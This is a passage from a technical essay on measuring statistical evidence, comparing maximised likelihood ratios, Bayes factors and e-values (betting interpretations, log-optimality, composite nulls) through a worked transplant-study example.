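In the transplant data, θ = 7/8 has a higher likelihood than any value up to 1/2, so by the first axiom the data support "θ = 7/8" over "θ is at or below 1/2". Since θ = 7/8 implies that θ is above 1/2, by the second axiom the data also support "θ is above 1/2" over "θ is at or below 1/2". The same argument works whenever the highest likelihood in one hypothesis exceeds the highest in the other. The axioms do not determine how strong the support is. Zhang finds it natural to measure the strength by the ratio of these two maximum likelihoods, but acknowledges that this doesn't follow from the axioms.

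*The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses* (Bickel, 2012) formalises inference to the best explanation, which the philosopher Schupbach describes as favouring the single best potential explanation of whatever needs explaining. A composite hypothesis then explains the data as well as its best member does. The hypothesis that θ is above 1/2 explains seven of eight through θ = 7/8, and the poor fit of θ = 0.999 doesn't count against it. In the 2014 paper, Bickel adds that the maximised likelihood ratio equals the Bayes factor from priors that put all their weight on the best-fitting value in each hypothesis, and proves that no other coherent measure has this kind of link to Bayes' theorem. These priors are unusual because nobody could have stated them before seeing the data.

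The extension lets us speak of evidence about a single hypothesis by comparing it with its complement. Royall thought this impossible in principle. The extension is also useful in early cancer trials, where physicians treat a few patients at one dose, then raise, lower or keep it depending on whether the rate of serious side effects seems to exceed a target. Zhang calculated the maximised ratios that the decision rules of several popular designs require. All are below 2, and two designs require much more evidence for lowering the dose than for raising it, which is hard to defend on safety grounds. Such small groups can establish little, since even if none of six patients has a serious side effect and the target rate is 30%, the ratio in favour of an acceptable dose is only 8.5.

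### Averaging and normalising

Another extension is to average the likelihood over each composite hypothesis, as a Bayes factor does, but this again requires a choice of prior. With the uniform priors used earlier, the ratio is 3.6 for "θ differs from 1/2" against "θ = 1/2" and 50 for "θ is above 1/2" against "θ is at or below 1/2". Maximising gives 12.6 in both comparisons. Averaging lowers the likelihood of every composite hypothesis, and in the second comparison it lowers the null's proportionally more. The probability of seven of eight falls from a maximum of 0.393 to an average of 0.218 for values above 1/2, and from 0.031 to 0.0043 for values up to 1/2.

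Normalised maximum likelihood starts from the best-fitting value, but corrects for how many different results the hypothesis could have fitted well. It comes from information theory, where Yuri Shtarkov introduced it in 1987 and Jorma Rissanen later made it a tool for choosing between models. The probability it assigns to a result x is

(highest likelihood for x) / (sum of the highest likelihoods for all possible results)

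If θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the highest likelihoods for zero to eight children are 1, 0.393, 0.311, 0.282, 0.273, 0.282, 0.311, 0.393 and 1. They add up to 4.245, whereas the probabilities of all results under any one θ add up to 1. Choosing the best θ after the event has therefore inflated the fit, and dividing by 4.245 removes the inflation. Seven of eight gets 0.393/4.245 = 0.093, which is 3.0 times its probability under θ = 1/2. The normalised distribution falls short of the best fit by the same factor for every possible result, and any other distribution would fall short by more for at least one. (The correction also makes the ratio average exactly 1 under the null, so 3.0 is an e-value.)

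| Extension | θ differs from 1/2, against θ = 1/2 | θ above 1/2, against θ at or below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Normalised | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Average over uniform priors | 3.6 | 50 |

The normalised ratio stays at 12.6 in the second comparison because the two hypotheses are mirror images, so both have a sum of 2.62 and the corrections cancel. When both hypotheses are simple, all three methods reduce to the ordinary likelihood ratio, so we can't choose between them by checking whether they agree with Hacking's law.

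Normalising has a drawback that the other two methods avoid. It depends on the physicians' plan, because the sum includes results that did not occur. If they had planned to stop at the first child to improve, the number of changers would have no upper limit. The highest likelihood for n changers shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the sum would be infinite and the normalised likelihood would not exist. The laboratory's 100 measurements, which averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, raise a similar problem. The average could in principle be any number, so the analyst has to limit its range. The normalised ratio against a mean of zero is 0.93 if averages between −1 and 1 count as possible, and 0.093 if the limits are −10 and 10. Widening the range has the same effect here as widening the prior of a Bayes factor.

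The methods can also disagree about which hypothesis the data favour. If five of eight children had become over-reactive, the maximised ratio would have favoured "θ differs from 1/2" by a factor of 1.3, while the uniform average would have favoured θ = 1/2 by 2.0 and the normalised ratio by 3.3. Anyone who prefers either of the last two methods must reject Zhang's second axiom, because θ = 5/8 fits the data better than θ = 1/2 and implies that θ differs from 1/2.

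Blume's main objection to extending the likelihood ratio to composite hypotheses was that there is no unique way to do it. He listed maximising, averaging and even minimising the likelihoods as possibilities. Zhang answers that most problems in statistics have several possible solutions, including the problem of measuring evidence itself, and that some of Blume's candidates are plainly bad. Minimising certainly is, because seven of eight is impossible if θ = 1. The lowest likelihood within "θ differs from 1/2" is therefore zero, and the ratio would favour the point null infinitely whenever the children split at all. Zhang rejects averaging because it requires information from outside the data. That leaves maximising as the objective choice, if objectivity matters most. A reader who wants to correct for flexibility will instead cut the first 12.6 in the table to about 3.

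### Nuisance parameters

Even a claim that fixes the parameter of interest, ψ, at a single value is often composite, because the model also contains an unknown nuisance parameter, λ. Likelihoodists have several methods for dealing with λ.

- The profile likelihood of ψ is the highest value of L(ψ, λ) over all λ.
- The conditional likelihood is the probability of the data given some summary of them, which the analyst chooses so that λ cancels.
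- The marginal likelihood is the probability of only that part of the data whose distribution does not depend on λ.
- The integrated likelihood averages L(ψ, λ) over a prior on λ.

In the transplant study, the nuisance parameter is δ, the chance that a child changes at all, and the likelihood for the full table of 21 children is proportional to

δ⁸(1 − δ)¹³ × θ⁷(1 − θ)

The likelihood is the product of a factor in θ and a factor in δ. Whether we maximise over δ, take the eight changers as given, or average over a prior for δ that is independent of θ, the factor in θ is θ⁷(1 − θ), so the maximised ratio is 12.6. The exact p-value, however, is 0.070 if we take the eight changers as given and 0.035 if we don't.

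When the parts do not separate, the methods can disagree sharply. Suppose a laboratory measures each of 100 specimens twice to estimate the variance of its instrument. The true variance is 1, and every specimen has its own unknown mean, which makes 100 nuisance parameters. The squared deviations of the measurements from their specimen's average typically add up to about 100. The profile likelihood sets each mean to that average, which makes the instrument look more precise than it is, and it favours a variance of 0.5 over the true value by a factor of about 240 million. The marginal likelihood uses only the difference between the two measurements of each specimen, in which the unknown mean cancels, and it favours the true value by a factor of 4.6 million.

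The comparison of two groups falls between these extremes. Choi and colleagues also computed likelihoods for the odds ratio, the odds of success on the first treatment divided by the odds on the second, in their table of one success in ten against five in ten, whose p-values ran from 0.049 to 0.143. They used a conditional likelihood, which conditions on the total of six successes, and a modified profile likelihood, which adjusts the ordinary profile likelihood for the uncertainty about λ.

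In all four of their example tables, the conditional and modified profile likelihoods were indistinguishable. The ordinary profile was close to both, and coincided with them when the two groups had the same observed success rate. For the table with one and five successes, the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting odds ratio against "no difference" is 6.89 with the conditional likelihood and 7.65 with the ordinary profile. These two methods treat the total quite differently, yet their ratios differ by 11%, while the largest p-value is almost three times the smallest.

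Choi and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that the total number of successes gives little information about which treatment is better. If two groups of ten have four successes between them, the first group may have had anywhere from none to four. Every split that favours the first treatment has an equal and opposite one that favours the second, so hardly any information is lost by taking the total as given. Doing so does leave only a few possible tables, which affects p-values but not likelihoods. With unequal groups, the total is slightly more informative and can be misleading. In one of their examples, it favoured the first treatment when the observed results favoured the second.

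Their finding covers only working likelihoods that eliminate the nuisance parameter and then maximise over the odds ratio. Other extensions of the likelihood ratio need not give about 7 for this table. If we instead average the likelihood over uniform priors on both success rates, with a uniform prior on the common rate under the null, the ratio falls to 2.7.

### The trick deck

Royall himself gives an awkward example for the law of likelihood. Someone shuffles a deck of cards and turns over the top one, which is the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if it consists of 52 aces of diamonds. The likelihood ratio is therefore 52 in favor of the trick deck, well past the benchmark for strong evidence. Any other card would have given equally strong support to a trick deck made up of 52 copies of that card.

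Royall was not troubled, since strong evidence need not overcome a sensible prior belief that trick decks are rare. Mayo disagrees in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*. She wants to distinguish a hypothesis built to fit the data from the same hypothesis stated in advance, even when both are equally plausible, and prior probabilities cannot do that. She also thinks it dangerous to rely on the analyst's beliefs to catch the error, because an analyst who already favors a theory will find the well-fitting hypothesis easy to believe.

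Royall's defence works for two simple hypotheses but does not carry over to the composite hypothesis that the deck is a trick deck, consisting of 52 copies of an unspecified card. By Zhang's second axiom, evidence for the all-aces deck is also evidence for this broader hypothesis, so the maximised ratio is 52 whatever card turns up. Yet a person who considers all 52 trick decks equally likely should not change the odds on trickery. The ace multiplies the odds on the all-aces deck by 52 but rules out the other 51 trick decks, and the two effects cancel. Averaging therefore gives a ratio of 1, as does normalising, because the highest likelihoods for the 52 possible cards add up to 52.

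This is a strong reason to doubt the second axiom, or at least that "support" in the axiom means what people usually mean by evidence. If every possible result would support a hypothesis, observing one of them should not make anybody more confident in it. The example also shows that the maximised ratio loses the meaning a ratio has for two simple hypotheses, where 52 means that the data are 52 times as probable under one as under the other. "The deck is a trick deck" gives the ace no definite probability, so a ratio of 52 cannot mean that here. Zhang concedes that, after the extension, the ratio can no longer be read as a Bayes factor that holds for any prior.

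*A measure of evidence based on the likelihood-ratio statistics* (2015) shows that the highest likelihood within a hypothesis, divided by the highest likelihood at any parameter value, is an upper bound on the hypothesis's posterior probability if its prior probability is small enough. In the transplant data, this ratio is 1/12.6 = 0.08 for the hypothesis that θ is at most 1/2, and the posterior probability is 0.02 with a uniform prior on θ.

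Ordinary statistical models have a milder version of the trick deck's flexibility, and it grows with the number of parameters. Zhang's large-sample theory gives the distribution of the maximised ratio when a point null is true. The ratio against the null exceeds 32 in about 0.8% of large samples with one unknown parameter, and in 73% with ten. The set of parameter values that fit within a factor of 8 of the best contains the truth about 96% of the time with one parameter, but only 6% of the time with ten. Several critics conclude that a fixed benchmark is useless without calibration, an adjustment for how often the ratio would mislead.

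Discarding information can also raise the maximised ratio. If an article reports p = 0.05 from a one-sided test of a normal mean, the maximised ratio against the null is 3.9. If it reports only that the test was significant at the 5% level, the ratio is 20, because a large enough effect would have made that result almost certain. Zhang, who derives both formulas, advises applying the method to the original data wherever possible.

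### Replacing the point null

In a smooth model, the maximised ratio can also never favour a point null over an alternative that contains every other value. Excluding the single value θ = 1/2 does not lower the alternative's maximised likelihood, because the alternative still contains values arbitrarily close to 1/2. If exactly four of the eight children had become over-reactive, the ratio would have been 1, the best possible result for the null. If the null were that a mean is zero, a million measurements averaging almost exactly zero would still give a ratio just above 1 for the alternative.

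Exceptions require a discontinuous likelihood. Bickel (2021), in *The sufficiency of the evidence, the relevancy of the evidence*, gives a stylised example in which some astronomical data have probability 1/8 under the big bang theory and at most 1/128 under any rival. The big bang theory is a single point hypothesis in this example, and its likelihood is at least 16 times that of any rival.

Bickel's main reply is to replace the point null with an interval, since few researchers believe that an effect is exactly zero. In the laboratory example, the null could again be that the mean lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The 100 measurements that average 0.2 then give a ratio of 1.6 against the null, compared with 7.4 against the point null. Suppose the laboratory then takes 10,000 measurements that average 0.02, which is again two standard errors from zero. The ratio against the point null is still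 7.4, but the ratio now favours the interval null by a factor of about 80 trillion. Bickel shows that, as data accumulate, the maximised ratio almost always comes to favour the correct one of two such interval hypotheses.

An interval null also makes misleading results rarer in small samples. If θ is exactly 1/2 and eight children change, the maximised ratio against the point null is at least 8 when the split is seven to one or eight to none, which has probability 7%. Against the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio reaches 8 only when the split is eight to none, which has probability 0.8%.

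This remedy requires someone to choose the ends of the interval, and the ratio depends on that choice. For the observed seven of eight, the ratio is 12.6 against θ = 1/2, 7.2 against the interval from 0.45 to 0.55, and 4.4 against the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Bickel suggests making the boundaries imprecise to reduce this sensitivity. A physician who knows how small an imbalance must be to be harmless has good reason to choose a particular interval. Without that knowledge, the interval's width is about as arbitrary as that of a default prior.

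Intervals do not suit every problem. A geneticist who screens thousands of genes often wants to know which have no effect, and Bickel warns that the maximised ratio can produce many false positives in such work because nothing pulls the estimates towards the null. He proposes combining two models for these problems. The first is realistic and gives every hypothesis its own free parameter. The second is much simpler and is used only to judge how many nulls are true. For each possible number of true nulls, the analyst multiplies the relative fit of a hypothesis in the first model by the relative fit of that number in the second, and takes the highest product.

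Bickel tried this on well-known data on coaching for a university entrance exam at eight sites. The plain maximised ratio favoured an effect at all eight, though only negligibly at some. After he fused the realistic model with a simple one in which each effect is either zero or two standard errors, the ratios favoured zero effect at most sites. He used two versions of the simple model, which handled the unknown number of true nulls differently. He considered the ratios from one version reasonable and those from the other too conservative, and he chose between them by judgement.

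## Choosing the bet for an e-value

An e-value must average at most 1 when the null is true, a limit that the definition of a maximised likelihood ratio doesn't impose. The analyst can choose any bet that meets this limit.

### A bet against the null

Suppose a bettor who doubts that θ = 1/2 starts with one dollar. Before each of the eight children changes, the bettor splits all the money between "becomes over-reactive" and "improves". If the null is true, the two outcomes are equally likely, so fair odds double the money placed on the correct one.

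A bettor who always puts 80% of the capital on "becomes over-reactive" and the rest on the opposite change multiplies the capital by 1.6 when the first happens and by 0.4 when the second does. After seven changes to over-reactive and one the other way, in any order, a starting dollar has become 1.6⁷ × 0.4 = 10.7 dollars. This is the likelihood ratio for θ = 0.8 against θ = 1/2, so betting on a value of θ is the same as computing its likelihood ratio against 1/2.

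The same holds for any two simple hypotheses. Let p(x) be the probability of result x under the null and q(x) its probability under the alternative. The null probabilities cancel, as they did for the 10.7, so q/p averages 1 under the null and is an e-value. Markov's inequality, which limits how often any e-value E gets large under the null, takes one line to prove:

1 ≥ average of E under the null ≥ (1/α) × P(E ≥ 1/α)

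This holds because E is never negative, so its average is at least 1/α times P(E ≥ 1/α). Under the null that average is at most 1, which gives P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α. The bound is often loose. For example, the bet on 0.8 gives an E of 10 or more only for seven or eight out of eight, which has probability 3.5% under the null, while the bound is 10%.

*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) compares an e-value to a one-dollar ticket whose payoff the bettor can spend on tickets for the next study. The payoffs then multiply, and the product is still an e-value even if the first result influenced the decision to run the second study.

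### What different bets pay

The definition leaves the bettor free to back any value of θ:

| Value backed | Pays for eight of eight | Seven | Six | Five | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 42.9 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 236 | 2.4 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

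Each row is a valid e-value, so the transplant data can yield 2.4, 2.9, 6.3, 10.7 or 12.2. A bettor could also put the whole dollar on "exactly seven" instead of backing a value of θ. That result has probability 1/32 under the null, so the bet would pay $32, the most any bet can pay for this result.

The bettor has to choose the bet before seeing the data. Someone who waits and then backs the best-fitting value, 7/8, gets the maximised ratio of 12.6, barely more than the 12.2 from backing 0.9 in advance. But the maximised ratio isn't an e-value, because its average under the null is 4.2 and an e-value's average can be at most 1.

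Because the maximised ratio can never fall below 1, the excess builds up from study to study. Suppose ten hospitals each observe eight changers, θ is 1/2 at all of them, and each hospital reports the maximised ratio. The product of the ten ratios would typically be around 220. With valid e-values, the average product would be at most 1.

### Log-optimality

Choosing the bet with the highest expected payoff leads to reckless betting, even if the bettor is convinced that θ = 0.8. That bet puts everything on eight of eight, which pays 256 and comes up 17% of the time if θ is 0.8. Its expected payoff is 43, compared with 11.7 for the bet that backs 0.8. But the bettor loses everything the other 83% of the time, and when payoffs multiply across a series of studies, a single zero wipes out all earlier winnings.

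When payoffs multiply, their logarithms add, so by the law of large numbers the long-run growth of the capital depends on the average logarithm of the payoff. A bettor who plans to keep betting should therefore maximise that average. An e-value that maximises it under the alternative is called log-optimal. The idea goes back to John Kelly's 1956 theory of gambling.

For two simple hypotheses, the log-optimal e-value is the likelihood ratio. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) gives a short proof from the fact that log y is never more than y − 1. Take any other e-value E and let y be E divided by q/p. Then the average of log y under the alternative is at most

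Σ q(x) × E(x) × p(x)/q(x) − 1 = Σ p(x) × E(x) − 1 ≤ 0

because E averages at most 1 under the null. So no e-value has a higher expected logarithm than q/p.

If θ is 0.8, a bettor who backs 0.8 typically has 4.7 dollars after eight children, where "typically" means the exponential of the average logarithm of the bettor's money. Backing 0.7 leaves 3.8 dollars, backing 0.9 leaves 3.3, and backing 0.99 leaves 15 cents.

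When both hypotheses are simple, the log-optimal e-value is therefore the likelihood ratio. A likelihoodist, a Bayesian and a bettor who compare θ = 0.8 with θ = 1/2 will all report 10.7. They agree only because the bettor has chosen to maximize the expected logarithm of the e-value, which the definition of an e-value doesn't require.

### When the null is composite

A composite null makes the bet harder to choose, because the payoff must average at most 1 under every distribution in the null. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, proved that a log-optimal e-value exists for any null against any simple alternative, and that it is essentially unique. They call it the numeraire, a finance term for the asset used to price all the others. Any other e-value divided by the numeraire averages at most 1 under the alternative.

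Sometimes the numeraire is easy to find. If the null is "θ is at or below 1/2", the bet on θ = 0.8 still averages at most 1 for every θ in the null. At θ = 0.4, for instance, it averages 0.88⁸ = 0.36. Larsson and colleagues show that if the numeraire for a smaller null is also an e-value for a larger one, it is the numeraire for the larger one too. The e-value is therefore still 10.7.

An older method, universal inference, divides the probability of the data under the alternative by the highest probability that any member of the null gives them. This also yields 10.7 for the transplant data, since 1/2 fits them best among values up to 1/2. But in general the method gives smaller e-values than it could, as a variant of one of Larsson and colleagues' examples shows.

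Suppose a laboratory measures a reference weight with an instrument whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. The null is that the instrument is biased by exactly one unit in an unknown direction, and the alternative is that it has no bias. By symmetry, the numeraire divides the alternative's density by the average of the two null densities, while universal inference divides it by the larger of the two. If the reading is 0.5 units too high, the numeraire gives 1.46 and universal inference gives 1.00. If the reading is exactly right, both give 1.65.

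Larsson and colleagues prove that the numeraire is never smaller than the universal inference e-value, and there are usually some results for which it is larger. Both carry the same guarantee, so the main reason to use universal inference seems to be that the numeraire may be harder to compute, as Ramdas and Wang note in their textbook, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024).

The numeraire may also stop being an e-value under a flexible stopping rule. Suppose the laboratory stops after one reading if that reading is too high and otherwise takes a second, then reports the numeraire for however many readings it has. If the instrument reads one unit high, the reported value averages 1.07, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value. If the instrument reads one unit low, the reported value averages 0.93. The mean of these two averages is 1 under any stopping rule, because the numeraire's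 denominator is the average of the two null densities, but a lopsided rule raises one and lowers the other. Universal inference avoids this by dividing by the larger density, which keeps its payoff at or below the likelihood ratio against either null.

The laboratory could also calculate the numeraire for each reading separately and multiply the results. The product is valid however the laboratory decides to stop. If two readings are both 0.5 units too high, the product is 2.1, the numeraire for the pair is 1.8, and universal inference gives 1.0. All three would be valid if the laboratory had committed to two readings. Chugg and colleagues count this kind of discrepancy against e-values, because the evidence in a sample should ideally be the same whether the data arrive all at once or in parts.

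### Bayes factors as e-values

A Bayes factor against a simple null is always an e-value, but one against a composite null usually isn't. With uniform priors, the Bayes factor for "θ above 1/2" against "θ below 1/2" was 50. If θ is 1/2 or just below it, that Bayes factor averages 5.7. It averages 1 only if θ is drawn from the uniform prior on 0 to 1/2.

Grünwald and colleagues found a way to fix this. The analyst may choose any prior within the alternative, and the theory then determines a matching prior within the null (or, in some cases, a limit of such priors) that makes the Bayes factor an e-value. The matching prior is the one whose averaged distribution is closest to the alternative's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio. With a uniform prior from 1/2 to 1, the matching null prior puts all its weight on 1/2, and the Bayes factor is 7.0. Grünwald and colleagues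 concede that a prior determined this way may feel "un-Bayesian", but they suggest that this may be a small drawback if it gives a Bayes factor that frequentists can accept.

The t-test is the best-known case where a Bayes factor with a standard prior is an e-value even though the null is composite. The laboratory's 100 measurements average 0.2, and their squares add up to 104. Suppose the standard deviation σ is now unknown. The null hypothesis that the mean is zero then contains one distribution for every possible σ.

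The analyst puts a prior on the effect size, δ = mean/σ, within the alternative, and uses a density proportional to 1/σ for σ under both hypotheses. This density has infinite total weight, which would normally rule out a Bayes factor, but its arbitrary constant is the same in the numerator and denominator and cancels. Averaging over σ then leaves a ratio that depends on the data only through the t statistic, the average divided by its estimated standard error, which is 1.99 here. Multiplying every measurement by the same number doesn't change t, so under the null t has the same distribution for every σ. The null is therefore a simple hypothesis about t, and the Bayes factor averages 1 under it whatever σ is.

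If δ has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the Bayes factor is

BF = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × [(1 + t²/(n − 1)) / (1 + t²/((n − 1)(1 + nτ²)))]^(n/2)

This gives 0.69 for τ = 1 and 2.1 for τ = 0.2, close to the 0.72 and 2.2 with a known standard deviation. The e-value therefore still depends on τ, and the guarantee only ensures that no choice of τ inflates it under the null. Betting on δ = 0.2 alone gives 7.0. Grünwald and colleagues prefer bets like this, on the smallest effect of interest, to the usual spread-out priors because such bets have considerably more power.

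The Bayesian reading can also fail when studies accumulate. *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"* (2024) points out that only the first in a sequence of e-values can be interpreted as a coherent Bayes factor. For example, the product of the Bayes factors from the laboratory's four batches of 25 measurements, 0.01, was the wrong total for a Bayesian who believed in one shared effect. It is still a valid e-value, though a very poor bet.

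### When the alternative is composite

Most bettors will not be sure that θ is 0.8. If they think only that θ is above 1/2, log-optimality no longer determines a single bet, because each value of θ has a different best bet.

One solution is to spread the dollar over many parameter values in proportion to a prior. This is the method of mixtures, and against a simple null it produces the Bayes factors from the earlier section, which were 7.0 for the uniform prior from 1/2 to 1 and 3.6 for the uniform prior from 0 to 1. The bettor is as free as the Bayesian to choose the prior, and a bad choice can reduce the winnings but does not affect the e-value's guarantee under the null.

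The bettor can also learn from the data while betting. After k children, of whom w became over-reactive, the bettor stakes a fraction (w + 1)/(k + 2) on the next child becoming over-reactive too. The transplant data then give an e-value of 3.6, whatever order the children changed in, the same as the uniform prior from 0 to 1. Staking the raw proportion w/k would fail, because after one over-reactive child the bettor would stake everything on the next, and would lose it all when the one child improved. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a similar method, which bets according to the distribution of the data so far, with optional smoothing.

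A bettor who wants neither a prior nor a learning rule can use the GROW criterion (growth-rate optimal in the worst case), which picks the e-value with the highest expected logarithm under the least favourable member of the alternative. For "θ above 1/2", the least favourable members lie just above 1/2, where a bet can win almost nothing, so the best choice is to keep the dollar and end with 1 whatever happens. The bettor can avoid this by leaving a gap between the null and the alternative. If the alternative is "θ is at least 0.7", the GROW bet is the one for θ = 0.7, and it returns 6.3 on the transplant data. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) uses such separated alternatives for the same reason and studies how fast the achievable growth shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

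Under REGROW, a relative version, the bettor minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible bet for the true θ. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (Arnold and Clerico, 2026) works this out for a single yes-or-no observation. Suppose the alternative is "θ above 1/2" and the bettor puts a fraction ε on "becomes over-reactive".

- If θ is barely above 1/2, the ideal bettor earns nothing, and the average logarithmic loss from staking ε is ½ log[1/(4ε(1 − ε))].
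- If θ is 1, the ideal bettor doubles the dollar, and staking ε falls short by log(1/ε).

The two shortfalls are equal when ε = 4(1 − ε), which gives ε = 0.8. In the worst case, the bettor then typically ends up with 80% of the ideal capital. If the alternative is "θ differs from 1/2", the answer is ε = 1/2, which means no bet.

Staking 0.8 on each of the eight children would give an e-value of 10.7, but this rule is optimal only for one child. Over eight, its worst shortfall is a factor of 1.25⁸ = 6.0. The uniform prior from 1/2 to 1 never falls short by more than a factor of 4.5, because it effectively adjusts later bets to the results from earlier children. Arnold and Clerico list the restriction to one round as a limitation and say that the problem is much harder with several. For large samples and a simple null, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* reports that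 a Jeffreys prior comes close to the REGROW optimum. The Jeffreys prior gives an e-value of 3.4 for the transplant data.

| How to bet on "θ above 1/2" | Pays for seven of eight |
|---|---|
| GROW | 1 |
| GROW, if θ is at least 0.6 | 2.9 |
| GROW, if θ is at least 0.7 | 6.3 |
| GROW, if θ is at least 0.8 | 10.7 |
| Uniform prior from 1/2 to 1 | 7.0 |
| REGROW for one child, repeated eight times | 10.7 |

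With enough data, the choice of bet matters much less, though that doesn't help with only eight children. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) defines a betting strategy as log-optimal for a whole set of alternatives if, whichever of them is true, no other strategy has a higher long-run growth rate. Betting with a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1 meets this definition. If θ is 0.8, then after 1,000 changers this strategy typically has about one-twentieth as much money as a bettor who knew the true value, but both have more than 10⁸⁰ dollars.

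*Regularized e-processes* (Martin, 2025) also lets investigators use knowledge too vague to form a prior, such as being 95% sure that a quantity exceeds 7. The method raises the e-value against values of the quantity that the investigator doubts, but its error guarantee holds only relative to what the investigator claims to know. A reader who disputes that claim therefore has no reason to accept the e-value.

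### Is the logarithm the right goal?

All of these criteria maximise some version of the expected logarithm. In *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, the econometrician Nick Koning (2024) objects to treating this as the universal target, arguing that the bettor's goal has to depend on the problem. That goal is a utility function, which expresses how much more a large payoff is worth than a small one.

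Koning shows that the classical theory of testing is a special case. If a payoff is worth its face value up to 1/α and anything above that adds no value, the best bet is the most powerful test at level α. For the transplant data with α = 5%, this bet pays 20 for seven or eight, uses the rest of the budget to pay 2.7 for six, and pays nothing otherwise. A classical test would reject at random with probability 2.7/20 for six, whereas he interprets the payoff of 2.7 directly as weaker evidence.

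| Utility of a payoff x | Pays for eight of eight | Seven | Six | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log x, if θ = 0.8 | 42.9 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| −1/x, if θ = 0.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| x, up to 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.9 | 0 |
| x, up to 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.7 | 0 |
| x, up to 100 | 100 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |

The bets in the last three rows are optimal for every θ above 1/2, because the most powerful test is the same for every such θ. A bettor who uses them has to choose α but not an alternative. Grünwald and colleagues point out that these bets score minus infinity on the logarithmic scale, because they can lose everything.

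The strength of the case for the logarithm depends on how long the betting will continue. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) acknowledges that the criterion may look arbitrary, but defends it because analysts often want to multiply e-values. In sequential sampling, the criterion also roughly minimises the expected time to reach any given threshold. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) calls the choice well-founded, but cautions that its optimality assumes a potentially infinite number of stages. The transplant study had only one stage, and its e-value was not going to be multiplied by later ones. If the physicians wanted only to know whether they could reject at 5%, Koning's capped utility suits them better.

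*Axioms for validity* (2026) takes the bet's dependence on its purpose further by treating an e-value as a label for a decision, so that a utility for decisions automatically gives one for e-values. This is a sensible basis for choosing a bet, but it gives up Royall's separation between what the data show and how to act. Two physicians with the same data, hypotheses and beliefs could report 10.7 and 20 because they have different uses for the answer. Koning argues in defence that a badly chosen utility tends to produce less evidence but doesn't invalidate it, since the guarantee under the null holds for every row of the table.

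Koning also wants e-values to have a fixed interpretation, in which an e-value of 10.7 is a rejection at level 1/10.7, or 9.3%. He criticises reading e-values on Jeffreys's scale, where 3.16 is treated as roughly equivalent to a rejection at 5%, although its reciprocal is 32%. On Koning's reading, the bet on 0.8 gives weaker evidence than the p-value of 0.035 seems to. Part of the difference arises because the e-value's guarantee holds even if the analyst picks the level after seeing the result.

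### The alternative behind every bet

The cautious bettor in the table, whose utility is −1/x, believes that θ = 0.8 but places the same bet as a bettor with logarithmic utility who believes that θ = 2/3. Nobody could tell from the payoffs alone which of them had placed it. Every e-value is equal to or less than a likelihood ratio for some alternative, whatever the bettor intended.

To see why, take an e-value E and a distribution p in the null, and let A be the average of E under p, which is at most 1. If A is above zero, define q(x) = p(x) × E(x)/A. These values are non-negative and add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution, and

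E(x) = A × q(x)/p(x) ≤ q(x)/p(x)

This explains why no bet can pay more than 32 for seven of eight, since q(x) is at most 1 and p(x) is 1/32. It is also another reason the maximised ratio isn't an e-value, since its q would have to add up to 4.2 instead of 1.

Chugg and colleagues take the bound as a sign of how close e-values are to likelihood ratios. A likelihoodist can always translate a bettor's result into a likelihood ratio, but the alternative hypothesis in that ratio may be one that nobody holds. For the 5% test above, q gives six of eight a probability of 29.7%, seven of eight 62.5%, eight of eight 7.8%, and everything else zero, which no theory about children's airways predicts.

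Chugg and colleagues give a more useful example from Ryabko and Monarev, who in 2005 tested random number generators by compressing their output. A compression program such as zip can rarely shorten a sequence of fair coin flips, and 2 raised to the number of bits saved is an e-value. If zip shortens 1,000 bits to 980, the e-value is 2²⁰, about a million. This is overwhelming evidence against fair coin flips, but it isn't evidence that zip's implicit probability distribution generated the bits. When the null is composite, q generally changes with p, so there may be no single implicit alternative for the e-value to support.

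The bound holds for every e-value, so it doesn't help in choosing a bet. E-values can still violate the likelihood principle, since two bettors with the same likelihood function can have different payoffs. The bound also doesn't imply that a small payoff supports the null. If six of the eight children had become over-reactive, a bettor who had backed θ = 0.99 would have had about two cents left. That would be strong evidence for θ = 1/2 over θ = 0.99, but the bettor who had backed 0.7 would have had 2.7 dollars.

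## Whether formal requirements single out one measure

Each kind of measure leaves the analyst something to choose, perhaps because the definitions are too weak. When the null is true, a p-value only has to fall at or below any level α with probability at most α, and an e-value only has to be nonnegative and average at most 1. Adding further conditions might leave only one candidate.

### Coherence

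Coherence is the condition that has caused the most trouble. It requires that if hypothesis A implies a broader hypothesis B, anything that counts against B must count at least as much against A, because A can't be true unless B is. The idea comes from multiple testing, where K. Ruben Gabriel argued in 1969 that anyone who rejects B should also reject A. Schervish (1996), in *P Values*, applied it to evidence and showed that p-values violate it.

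The p-values for the transplant data violate this requirement. If θ = 1/2, then θ is at most 1/2, but the exact p-value is 0.070 (two-sided) for the first claim and 0.035 (one-sided) for the second. At the 5% level, an analyst would reject the claim that θ is at most 1/2 but not the claim that it equals 1/2. Schervish cites a lawsuit, E.E.O.C. v. Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, in which the plaintiff's expert had to explain to a judge why the right p-value was the one-sided 0.037 and not the two-sided 0.074.

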